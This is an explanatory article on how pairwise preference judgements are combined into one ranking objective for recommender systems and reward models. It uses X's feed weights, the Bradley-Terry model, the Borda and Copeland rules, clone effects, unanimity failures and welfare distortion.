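# Combining many people's pairwise preference judgements into one objective for a recommender system

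## Why does a recommender need one objective, and what are pairwise judgements?

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, posts, songs or products to show a person, and in what order, from far more than that person could look through. To choose, the system needs an objective, which is a quantity that its designers want the recommendations to maximise. Most large platforms build that quantity from behaviour such as clicks, likes and viewing time. Designers can also ask people what they value, and one of the simplest questions is which of two items they prefer.

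One such answer is easy to use, but a million answers from a hundred thousand people are harder to use, because people disagree and the designers still need one score or one ranking policy. Scholars of social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, have worked on similar problems since the eighteenth century. Engineers have mostly fitted a statistical model to the pooled answers. Whether or not they intend it, this amounts to choosing a voting rule, roughly the Borda count, which credits an item for every rival it beats.

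### From candidates to a sorted feed

X, the social network that went by the name Twitter until July 2023, publishes code for its "For You" feed, so it makes a convenient example. According to the description that X (2026) released with the code in May, every request for a feed sets off the same sequence. The system gathers candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts by strangers whose numerical representations lie close to the user's own. It drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. A neural network then takes in the user's recent history and predicts, for each remaining post, how likely this user is to take each of fifteen actions. Most of these are signs of interest (like, reply, repost, follow the author), and four are signs of the opposite (mute, block, report, tap "not interested"). A weighted sum turns the fifteen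 probabilities into one number:

score of post i for user u = Σₐ wₐ × P(user u takes action a on post i)

The system sorts by that number and keeps the top of the list. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of a later release, reports that the system gathers a few thousand candidates, selects 50 and shows 35.

The weighted sum serves as the objective, which the system needs to rank posts that do better on different measures. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while another has a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. Even perfect predictions wouldn't settle which goes first; somebody has to decide how much a reply counts relative to a like. If each counts for 1, the first post wins by 0.11 to 0.05. If a like counts for 0.5 and a reply for 5, as they did at X in August 2026, the second wins by 0.16 to 0.10. If the second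 post also has a 0.2% chance of a "not interested" tap, which carried a weight of −43.2 that month, its score drops to about 0.07 and the first post leads again.

### The weights at Twitter and X

In April 2023, Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten types of engagement, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. These included retweets, replies, watching an embedded video and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Twitter had just published the weights it used. NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reports the first version, in which a like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered as 75 retweets. A later account, *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, gives 13.5 for a reply. The difference probably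 reflects an early revision, since the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* noted that the file on GitHub had already changed once.

By late 2026 X had replaced the prediction model and most of the numbers, but the objective was still a weighted sum. X's description from May contained no weights. The company added working values on 13 August, and Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab. The best available account for early December is *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, an X user who goes through each release with an AI model's help. Mick counts 31 scores in the formula and gives several new values.

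| Predicted action | Twitter, spring 2023 | X, August 2026 | X, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost (retweet) | 1 | 1 | not given |
| Reply | 27, then 13.5 | 5 | not given |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | not given | not given |
| Share by copying the link | not given | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | not given | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block the author | not given | −31.2 | −31.2 |
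| Mute the author | not given | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | not given | −234 | −234 |

The weights in such a table multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will, for example, report the post, not the number of reports it has received. After the August release, people concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a comment to the code to correct them. Antipov explains that the average predicted chance of a report is more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like, so the weight for reports has to be large for the prediction to affect the ranking at all.

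Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, since doubling every weight leaves the order unchanged. The penalty for "not interested" rose in four steps between August and December, but the weight on a like rose faster. Measured in likes, the penalty therefore fell from 86.4 to 78.7, while measured in copied links it grew from 2.2 to 2.8. X changed how much it values these actions relative to each other, which no single entry in the table shows.

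X also adjusts the sum after computing it. JOPR describes a discount on each further post by the same author, a multiplier of 0.75 on posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and a final reshuffle for variety. The list of actions also keeps changing. Elon Musk, who owns X, announced in October 2026 that the company was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). In December, Mick found that the formula already had a term for finishing a video, with a weight of zero.

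People choose all these weights. Platforms commonly test rival ranking algorithms on live users and keep the ones that bring people back, which measures what retains users much more directly than what they value. Most platforms don't publish their weights. In *Better Feeds* (2025), an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute asked them to do so.

### What stays common to everyone in a personalised feed

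Two users of X will see quite different feeds because the predictions differ, but they still share an objective, which has to combine their preferences. This is clearest in the weights, which are the same for everyone with a few exceptions (some settings vary between experimental groups, and the reply weight rises from 5 to 20 on original posts when viewer and author follow each other). Counting a reply as ten likes may suit people who reply mostly to friends. It may serve badly those who reply mostly to posts that make them angry and like the ones they enjoy, however well the system predicts what each person will do.

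Some scores also depend only on the item. For example, the spam labels X attaches to posts are the same for every viewer, although X acts on them more strictly when the viewer doesn't follow the author. In the extreme case, a platform gives each video one quality rating and ranks by it, so every viewer gets the same ranking.

A reward model is a function that engineers fit to preference data so that it gives each item, or each item for a given user, a numerical score. Engineers often train one on everybody's pooled judgements. If its inputs describe the item but not the judge, it has to give an item the same score for every user, so training must settle the judges' disagreements somehow. Adding information about users helps only where that information distinguishes them. New users have no history, and two people with the same history may want different things for reasons the system has never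 observed. The system treats users it can't distinguish alike, so its single objective for them is some kind of compromise between what they want.

### Why ask people to compare?

A pairwise comparison is one person's judgement of which of two items is better. Sometimes the person also indicates how sure they are or how strong their preference is, for example by moving a slider further towards the item they prefer.

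People use rating scales differently, so average ratings can put items in the wrong order, even though a mark out of ten seems to contain more information than a preference. Suppose Ana gives good videos a 9 and poor ones a 7, while Ben gives good videos a 6 and poor ones a 3. If Ana rates only the poor video and Ben only the good one, the poor video averages 7 and the good one 6. Either of them would have preferred the good video if they had compared the two. More generally, suppose person u gives item i a rating of aᵤ + bᵤvᵤ(i), where vᵤ(i) is how much they value the item and bᵤ is positive. Which of two items i and j they rate higher then depends only on whether vᵤ(i) is larger than vᵤ(j), and not on their personal offset aᵤ or stretch bᵤ.

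But a comparison doesn't show whether both items are excellent or both are rubbish. Unless it records the strength of the preference, it also removes real differences in how strongly people feel, along with differences in how widely they spread their marks. A thousand videos make 499,500 pairs, so nobody will judge more than a small fraction of them, and a model has to predict the rest.

### The Bradley-Terry model

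The usual choice of model goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 (Ernst Zermelo had found it in 1929, for rating chess players). Each item i has a score sᵢ, and the chance that i beats j is the logistic function, written σ, of the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

If two items have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An item that scores 1 higher than the other has about a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 higher has about an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them, and it is common to fix one item's score at zero.

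To fit the scores, let nᵢⱼ be the number of times that people preferred i to j. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a set of scores accounts for the answers, is

ℓ(s) = Σ nᵢⱼ ln σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

with the sum running over every ordered pair of items. The fitting procedure looks for the scores that make it largest. Setting the derivative with respect to sᵢ to zero gives a condition that is easy to put into words: each item's expected number of wins under the model must equal the number of wins it actually had.

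Suppose people compare three videos, K, L and M, ten times per pair. K beats L 8 times, K beats M 7 times, and L beats M 6 times, so K has 15 wins, L has 8 and M has 7. With M's score fixed at zero, the best-fitting scores are about 1.17 for K and 0.15 for L. The log-likelihood is −18.1 at these scores, compared with −20.8 when all three scores are equal.

| Pair | Observed share of wins | Share under the fitted model |
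|---|---|---|
| K over L | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| K over M | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| L over M | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The predicted totals match the answers exactly (win probabilities of 0.74 and 0.76 give K its 15 wins in 20), but the predictions for individual pairs don't. In the answers, K did better against L than against M, even though L beat M. No set of scores can reproduce both results, because a model with one number per item always predicts that K will do better against the opponent with the lower score. With ten judgements per pair, the mismatch could well be luck, but with ten thousand it would be evidence that one score per item can't describe these people's preferences.

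In practice, engineers usually train a neural network to compute sᵢ from the item's content, rather than fitting a separate score for each item. They adjust the network to increase the same log-likelihood, and the resulting reward model can also score items nobody has compared. They usually add a penalty on extreme scores, because an item that won all its comparisons would otherwise get an infinite score.

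### Comparisons inferred from clicks

Asking people takes their time, and platforms already hold enormous records of what people clicked. In 2009 Steffen Rendle and colleagues proposed a way to treat those records as comparisons, under the name Bayesian Personalized Ranking, or BPR. If user u clicked item i and didn't click item j, BPR counts that as u preferring i to j. Each user now has their own score x(u, i) for each item, and training maximises

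Σ ln σ(x(u, i) − x(u, j)) − λ‖Θ‖²

over triples of a user, a clicked item and an unclicked one. Θ stands for all the model's parameters, and the term with λ is the penalty on extreme values. Apart from that penalty, this is the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood with a score for each user.

At each training step, the program draws a user, one item they clicked and a random item they haven't clicked. It then adjusts the parameters to increase the gap, which is the clicked item's score minus the other's. The size of the adjustment is proportional to 1 − σ(gap). A gap of 0.2 gives a factor of 0.45, while a gap of 3 gives 0.05, so the largest adjustments come from pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or barely ranks correctly.

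Each score is usually the dot product of a user vector and an item vector, and all users share the same item vectors. BPR can therefore predict that someone will like a video they have never seen. Everyone's clicks also affect each person's recommendations, especially for people with few clicks of their own.

Explicit comparisons are better evidence than inferred ones, though both go into the same formula. Somebody who answers "which of these two is better?" has looked at both items, whereas somebody who clicked i and not j may never have seen j. In the standard form of BPR, which draws j from everything the user hasn't clicked, the user won't have seen j in most pairs. A more careful version draws j only from items the user probably saw, such as posts they scrolled past on the way to the one they opened. Even then, the click records which headline attracted them, and they might have judged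 differently after reading both posts.

### What people do and what they say

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from people's behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Milli and colleagues apply this distinction to feeds. A system that ranks by predicted engagement treats engagement as a sign that the user wanted to see the post, so it relies on revealed preferences. To measure stated preferences, the researchers asked users, for individual tweets, whether they wanted to see tweets like that one.

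Some evidence is both behaviour and a stated judgement. Tapping "not interested" is one example, and X adds its prediction that a user would do so to the same sum as the likes. Neither kind of evidence is a fully reliable guide to what someone values, because people click in haste or on impulse, and when asked for their opinion they may describe the person they would like to be. Behaviour and stated preferences also differ in real feeds. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (August 2026) reported a study which found that X's algorithm wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest.

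### Careless judges and judges who disagree

Suppose 100 people compare two videos and 70 prefer the first. This split has two quite different possible explanations. One is noise, where the first video is better by everybody's standards but each person has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong one by mistake. The other is that preferences are heterogeneous, so nobody has made a mistake, and 70 people want the sort of thing the first video offers while 30 want something else.

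The Bradley-Terry model fits the same scores in both cases, with a gap of ln(70/30), or about 0.85, but the gap means different things. If the judges are careless, it measures how easy the better video is to recognise. Collecting more answers then works well, because a majority of a hundred people who are each right 70% of the time is almost certain to be right. If the judges want different things, the gap measures how the population divides. More answers will measure that division more precisely, but the thirty people who prefer the other video will still get the wrong one.

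The count alone isn't enough to distinguish noise from heterogeneity, but asking the same people again would be. If the disagreement is all noise, and people make mistakes independently each time, a person's two answers will agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. If it is all heterogeneity, they will always agree. Real data will usually fall somewhere between. A platform that asks each person about each pair only once can't make this comparison, but it can still look for patterns across pairs, such as whether the people who prefer the second video here also agree with one another on other pairs.

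An engineer can't learn much from a good fit about whether the judges were careless, either. Suppose each person's value for an item is sᵢ plus a fixed personal quirk, drawn independently across people and items from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel. Every person is then perfectly consistent and all the variation comes from differences between people, yet the pooled answers still follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

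### The three-video example

A single small case will serve to compare different ways of combining judgements. A platform has 100 users and three videos, A, B and C. Of the users, 51 rank A above B and B above C. The other 49 rank B above C and C above A. Video C is a re-upload of B in lower quality, which is why everybody puts it below B. If each user compares every pair once, the answers are these:

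| Pair | Users who prefer the first | Users who prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 51 | 49 |
| A and C | 51 | 49 |
| B and C | 100 | 0 |

Every user would give the same answers tomorrow, so there is no noise, and the two groups want different things. We also assume that the platform can't tell which group a user belongs to, so it has to use one ranking for everyone. The rankings don't show how strongly anyone feels. The 51 might be nearly indifferent between A and B, or they might care about little else.

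A wins both of its contests by two votes each. But everyone who ranks A first ranks B second, while everyone who ranks B first ranks A last.

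## What voting rule does fitting one score to everyone apply?

In the three-video example, A beats each of the others by 51 votes to 49. That makes it the Condorcet winner, the item that a majority prefers to every other item. Yet a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same votes puts B first, because with enough data and a separate score for every item, the model ranks items by their Borda scores, and B has the highest.

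An item's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the corresponding election rule in the eighteenth century. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last. In the example, A gets 102 points, B gets 149 and C gets 49. Dividing by 200, the most a video could get, gives Borda scores of 0.51, 0.745 and 0.245.

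An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking, score or policy. An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that loss functions, the quantities that training minimizes, act as implicit aggregation rules throughout machine learning. A short proof shows that the Bradley-Terry loss acts as one.

### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

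Write p(i, j) for the share of people who prefer item i to item j, so that p(i, j) + p(j, i) = 1. Suppose the platform knows these shares exactly and compares every pair equally often. Maximising the log-likelihood is then the same as minimising the population loss

L(s) = −Σ p(i, j) ln σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items.

For each rival j, the score sᵢ appears in two terms of the loss, one for the people who prefer i and one for those who prefer j. The derivative of ln σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), which equals σ(−x). The two terms therefore contribute

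−p(i, j) [1 − σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)] + p(j, i) σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) − p(i, j)

to the derivative of the loss with respect to sᵢ. At the minimum, these contributions add up to zero over all rivals, so

Σⱼ σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) = Σⱼ p(i, j)

This is the condition that an item's predicted wins equal its actual wins. The right-hand side is also the item's Borda score times the number of rivals.

It remains to show that a higher Borda score means a higher fitted score. We add ½, the model's probability that an item beats itself, to both sides. The left-hand side becomes f(sᵢ), where f(t) = Σₖ σ(t − sₖ) and the sum now includes every item. The function f is the same for every item and strictly increasing. So if i has a higher Borda score than j, then f(sᵢ) > f(sⱼ), and therefore sᵢ > sⱼ. The same steps in reverse show that a higher fitted score means a higher Borda score.

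The proof makes no assumption about where the shares come from, so it covers careless judges as well as judges who disagree.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the result's history in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Zermelo's paper already contains the equation between predicted and actual wins, and Bradley and Terry found it again, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that a Bradley-Terry model had generated the answers. In 2009 Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, later applied it to chatbot training, where developers fit a reward model to people's choices between two answers. Their version covers any "hidden context", meaning information that affects a judgement but is not given to the model, such as who the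 judge is.

### What the theorem assumes

Real platforms meet the theorem's conditions only roughly, because they have limited data and rarely fit each item's score independently. They also usually add the penalty on extreme scores, which Siththaranjan and colleagues write as (λ/2) Σ sᵢ². This penalty adds λsᵢ to the left-hand side of the first-order condition. The left-hand side still rises with sᵢ, so the scores still rank items by Borda score.

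The choice of pairs matters more, because it helps determine which voting rule the platform applies. If a platform draws both videos in each pair independently from a pool where popular videos are more common, the theorem still holds, but the Borda score becomes the win rate against that pool. With other ways of choosing pairs, the fitted ranking can differ from the Borda ranking. Suppose the platform in the example never asked anyone to compare B with C. The model could then match the other two results exactly, and A would come first. People who collect comparisons often oversample particular kinds of item, such as long or controversial ones, according to Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation*.

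### How a poor copy changes the winner

With A's score fixed at zero, the best-fitting scores in the three-video example are about 0.71 for B and −0.80 for C.

| Pair | Share in the answers | Share under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| A over C | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

A almost ties with both B and C, which could only happen in the model if all three had similar scores. But B always beats C, so B's score has to be far above C's. The best fit puts A between them, and the model then predicts that B beats A 67% of the time, when B actually loses narrowly.

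Without C, A beats B by 51 to 49, and the model ranks A first. Adding C gives A 51 more wins and B 100 more, which moves B above A even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

In voting theory, B and C are clones, because no voter ranks anything between them. In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman introduced the requirement that adding clones shouldn't change the outcome, and the Borda count fails it. Suppose there were nine poor copies of B instead of one, and 90 users out of 100 ranked A first, then B, then the copies. The other ten rank B first, then the copies, then A. A gets 900 points and B gets 910. So someone who wanted B to win could upload bad copies of it, as long as the platform included them in its comparisons.

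The copies don't have to be worse than the original. Suppose 60% of users prefer a cooking video to a football clip, 65% prefer the football clip to a news clip, and users are evenly split between the cooking video and the news clip. The cooking video has a Borda score of 0.55 and the football clip has 0.525. If somebody uploads an identical copy of the news clip, 65% of users prefer the football clip to the copy too, so its score rises to 0.567. The cooking video only ties with the copy, so its score falls to 0.533.

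### Weighting items by how unusual they are

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose giving less weight to items that have close neighbours. Each item is a point in a space of features. Pick a random location in that space, and let w(i) be the chance that i is the nearest item to it. The new loss is

L(s) = −Σ w(i) w(j) p(i, j) ln σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) + (λ/2) Σ w(i) sᵢ²

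Three items at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a unit square have weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-copy of the third item at (0.9, 1), the near-copy gets a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight falls to 0.025. Together they have 0.42, not much more than the original had alone, so the other two items lose little weight.

The fitted scores then follow a weighted win rate, in which beating an item counts in proportion to its weight. If the cooking video and the football clip each have a weight of 1/3 and the two news clips have 1/6 each, the cooking video comes first again, as it did before the copy was added. Procaccia and colleagues prove that under their assumptions a copy's effect on the scores becomes arbitrarily small as the copy gets closer to the original, and that the ordinary penalised fit has no such guarantee.

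They also tried the method on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to write them and to simulate three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, descriptions about romance scored highest on the original data, but those about art scored highest once the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted loss, the scores barely changed. The experiment shows that the problem can occur with text and neural networks, though the researchers point out that it doesn't show how often.

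Weighting still doesn't make A win in the three-video example. If A has a weight of ½ and B and C have ¼ each, B wins, though the model's predicted probability that B beats A falls from 67% to 62%. The guarantee assumes that people's values change smoothly with an item's features and that their choices are noisy, so users should split almost evenly between two nearly identical items. They don't do so for B and C, because everyone notices the drop in quality. A platform that recognised C as a re-upload would do better to leave it out of the comparisons. When the copies are less obvious, someone also has to choose which features to use for measuring distance, and Halpern and colleagues note that the result is only as good as that choice.

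Rankings of AI models have the same weakness, since they often use Bradley-Terry scores and companies can choose which models to enter. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tests a weighting based on rank instead of distance. The method orders the models by how many others each beats head-to-head, then gives the model in place r a weight of 1/r. It needs no measure of similarity, but it can change the ranking even when nobody has tried to manipulate the results.

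### Taking a majority vote first

Some developers collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's answer. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent chatbot projects have done this, treating the minority's answers as noise. Discarding those answers changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland. Each p(i, j) becomes either 1 or 0, so an item's Borda score becomes the share of its rivals that it beats by a majority, which is how the Copeland rule ranks items.

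In the example, A has two majority wins, B has one and C has none, so the Copeland rule ranks A first. The rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first, because no other option can win every contest.

But Copeland's rule counts A's 51–49 win over B the same as B's 100–0 win over C. If two of the 51 users switched to the other group's ranking, A would lose both its contests and fall from first place to last, although its Borda score would fall only from 0.51 to 0.49. Copeland's rule can also be affected by duplicates, because each copy of a video that beats B but loses to A adds a win for A and none for B.

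### When the model overrules everybody

When every item has its own free score, as we have assumed so far, the Bradley-Terry fit can't reverse a unanimous preference. If everybody prefers i to j, then anyone who prefers j to a third item also prefers i to that item, so i has the higher Borda score.

In practice, a reward model computes scores from an item's features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this protection then no longer holds. They studied linear scores, where the model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. For some populations and sets of items, the best fit ranks one item above another that every person prefers to it. The proof covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of similar losses. It uses six items, three of them slightly displaced copies of the other three.

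An example with four videos and 100 users shows how this happens. Each additional joke per minute raises a video's value by 1 point for 80 users and lowers it by 1 point for the other 20. Each additional point of sound quality raises its value by 0.1 points for all 100 users. Every user compares every pair of videos once.

| Video | Jokes per minute | Sound quality (0–10) | Value to the 80 | Value to the 20 | Fitted score |
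|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 10 | 4 | −2 | 1.78 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.79 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.06 |

S is identical to R except for slightly better sound, and all 100 users prefer S. Yet the best linear fit gives jokes a weight of 0.79 and sound quality a weight of −0.058, so better sound lowers the score and S ranks below R.

The other five pairs cause this, because they all split 80–20 however many more jokes one video has. A score based on jokes alone would overstate how often P beats R and understate how often Q beats R. A higher weight on jokes would help with Q, but it would push P's score, already too high, even higher. P is also the only video with really good sound, so a negative weight on sound brings its score back down. Getting S and R wrong adds little error by comparison, because their features are so similar that the model would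 predict close to 50% for any moderate weight on sound.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a more general account. When people disagree, the loss penalises large score differences, which limits how much the fitted scores can differ overall. Comparisons between items with very different features, or in directions that occur often in the data, largely determine where the scores differ. A unanimous preference over a small and unusual difference may have hardly any influence.

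A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve this. Hollender and Kraiczy construct failures for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on their parameters. They conjecture that larger networks can fail in the same way. Their proofs use carefully placed items to show that such failures exist, so they don't measure how often a working recommender goes against a unanimous preference. Complete unanimity is also rare in a large population, but the mechanism doesn't depend on it. There is no obvious reason why a 95% majority's preference for slightly better sound quality would be safe from being overruled.

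### Ways to restore unanimity

Ge and colleagues' remedy is a variant of the Copeland rule that considers only rankings that a linear score can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. They prove that replacing individual answers with majority votes isn't enough, because any linear rule that uses only majority preferences can reverse a unanimous one.

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data. They prove that a linear fit respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space equally and the two items in each pair are always the same distance apart. Engineers can make the distances equal by rescaling the feature differences before computing the loss. Covering the directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones. Even then, the fitted ranking can contradict a consistent set of majority preferences.

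A third approach adds a separate correction to each item's linear score. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) points out that with d features and more than d + 1 items, a linear score can't produce most of the possible rankings. The example has two features and four videos, so it exceeds that limit. The paper looks for the smallest corrections that satisfy requirements such as unanimity. In the example, adding 0.06 to S's score would put it above R. But each correction applies to only one item, so this approach helps less with a video that nobody has compared.

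Richer features bring the model closer to having a free score for every item, but Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that they also have a drawback. They split the model's excess loss (how much worse it predicts than someone who knew every p(i, j)) into two parts. The embedding loss comes from features that make different items look alike, and the agreement cost comes from preferences that no single score per item can reproduce.

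Their example has three items in a cycle, where two-thirds of people prefer the first to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. If the features can't distinguish the first item from the third, the model has to predict a tie between them. Features that distinguish all three reveal the cycle, which no set of scores can fit. In experiments on synthetic data and on real preferences over jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the researchers added dimensions. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

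The split is exact, but it doesn't imply that richer features make the best possible fit worse. If the new features include all the information in the old ones, a sufficiently flexible model can always give the same scores as before. In the three-item cycle, the best fit has an excess loss of about 0.057 per comparison with either set of features. The richer features only change how that loss is labelled, from embedding loss to agreement cost. If the loss is lowest at an intermediate level of feature richness, the cause must be something else, such as restrictions on the scores or imperfect fitting. Dong and colleagues do establish that better features can't remove the part of the loss that comes from cycles.

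### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem that people often take to mean that no fair voting rule exists. It concerns rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more items into one collective ranking. Arrow showed that no such rule can meet all of these requirements:

- If everybody prefers i to j, the collective ranking puts i above j.
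- No single person's ranking always decides the result.
- The collective order of i and j depends only on how each person orders those two items.

Borda gives up only the last requirement, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the 51 users who put A first swap B and C in their rankings. Nobody has changed their order of A and B, but A now has 102 points, C has 100 and B has 98, so A has overtaken B. These users would have a reason to lie about C if they knew how the platform combined their answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of the same incentive for people who judge chatbot answers.

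There is a case for giving up independence. As Stanford's chapter explains, Borda satisfies a weaker version, in which the collective choice between two items may also depend on how many items each person ranks between them. Someone who ranks eight videos between A and B probably cares more about the difference than someone who ranks A and B next to each other. The number of videos in between is weak evidence of how strongly people feel, and uploading copies distorts it, but a rule that satisfies strict independence can't use it at all.

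Some rules can still be better than others. The theorem requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, but real preferences may be more orderly. For example, if users differ only in their ideal video length, and each likes a video less the further its length is from that ideal, majority preferences can't form a cycle. The theorem also doesn't cover systems that use measures of how strongly people feel that are comparable across users, choose at random among items (as maximal lotteries do), or give different users different rankings.

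### Is the Borda count a good rule?

There is a respectable case for the Borda count. In 1974 Peyton Young showed that it is the only voting rule that meets a short list of requirements, which *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) sets out for complete rankings. The names of the items mustn't matter. With only one voter, the result must be that voter's ranking. If every pair is tied, the whole result must be a tie. And if two separate groups each put i above j, the combined population must do so too. This last requirement is attractive for a platform that operates in many countries. It would be odd if French users and Canadian users each ranked cooking above football, but pooling their answers reversed the order, as can happen under the Copeland rule.

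Borda also favours widely acceptable items over items that divide people. Many designers would welcome this in a recommender, especially if they think ranking by engagement rewards divisive posts. In the three-video example, 49 users put A last and nobody puts B last, so B looks like a sensible compromise.

B has this status only because C is included. Without C, 51 users put B last. People's preference for B over a bad copy of itself is no evidence that B is a good compromise with A. The argument for broad acceptability is much stronger when the alternatives are a fair sample of what the platform could recommend, and a platform that accepts uploads from anyone can't assume that they are.

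Even with a fair sample, the winner can be a video that is nobody's favourite. Suppose half the users rank four videos X, M, N, Y, and the other half rank them Y, M, N, X. X and Y get 150 points each, N gets 100, and M wins with 200. Whether this is a good result depends on how strongly people feel, which the comparisons don't record. It's a poor result if people love their first choice and find M merely tolerable, but a good one if they like M almost as much as their first choice and can't stand their last.

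## How much about users' welfare can comparisons reveal?

Average welfare is the mean, over users, of how much each user values what the platform recommends. If vᵤ(i) is the value that user u places on item i, and there are N users, the average welfare of item i is

W(i) = (1/N) Σᵤ vᵤ(i)

To find the item with the highest average welfare, a platform needs to know how strongly people feel. Comparisons don't record this if users always choose the video they value more. The table gives two possible sets of values for the three-video example, on a scale from 0 to 1.

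| | The 51 users' values for A, B, C | The 49 users' values for A, B, C | W(A) | W(B) | W(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild majority | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.949 | 0.245 |
| Keen majority | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.025 |

The rankings are the same in both rows, so the platform gets identical answers. But with a mild majority B is almost twice as good as A, and with a keen majority A is five times as good as B. No rule that uses only these answers can reliably choose the better video in both cases, and collecting more answers wouldn't help.

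### What users' mistakes reveal

Real users are less consistent, which makes their answers more informative. Somebody who is almost indifferent between two videos may choose either, while somebody who loves one and can't stand the other will rarely choose the wrong one. Suppose each user follows a Bradley-Terry model of their own:

P(u prefers i to j) = σ(β(vᵤ(i) − vᵤ(j)))

The number β is called the temperature, although a higher β means fewer mistakes. It sets how reliably users choose a perfect video (value 1) over a worthless one (value 0). If they get that choice wrong 1% of the time, β is ln 99, or about 4.6.

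At that β, A wins 32% of its comparisons with B if the majority is mild and 69% if it is keen. The counts now differ between the two cases, and the better video wins most of the comparisons in each.

If one person could compare the same two videos many times, making independent mistakes each time, a platform could work out the difference in value from how often they chose each video. Usually it gets one answer each from many people, so it learns only the average of their choice probabilities. This average would depend only on the average difference in value if the probabilities rose in a straight line with the difference, but the logistic curve flattens out as the difference grows. A user who values one video 0.1 more than another chooses it 61% of the time, and a user who values it 1 more chooses it 99% of the time. The second user's preference is ten times as strong, but their choice probability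 is only about four times as far from 50%.

Suppose 10% of users value a chess lecture at 1 and a travel film at 0, while the other 90% value the film at just under 0.048 and the lecture at 0. With β at 4.6, each video wins exactly half the time, although average welfare is 0.10 for the lecture and 0.043 for the film. If we swap the values users assign to the two videos, each still wins half the time, but the film now has the higher average welfare. The platform couldn't tell which of these populations it has, even with unlimited data.

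Halpern and colleagues point out that the same problem arises with any non-linear link between values and choices, even with only two items. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes another difficulty. A type of model may fit each individual's choices but not the combined choices of the population.

### How large can the loss be?

Even if a platform can't identify the best item, it may be able to find one that is nearly as good. Distortion measures how far a method can fall short. For a method f, let W(f) be the average welfare it delivers with unlimited comparisons. Its distortion is

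dist(f) = the largest value, over all possible populations, of maxᵢ W(i) / W(f)

A method with a distortion of 1 always finds the best item, and one with a distortion of 2 may deliver only half the available welfare.

If users never make mistakes, the Borda count has infinite distortion. It chooses B in the three-video example. If we lower the 0.1s in the keen-majority row towards zero, and the 0.05 with them, B's value approaches zero while A's stays at 0.51.

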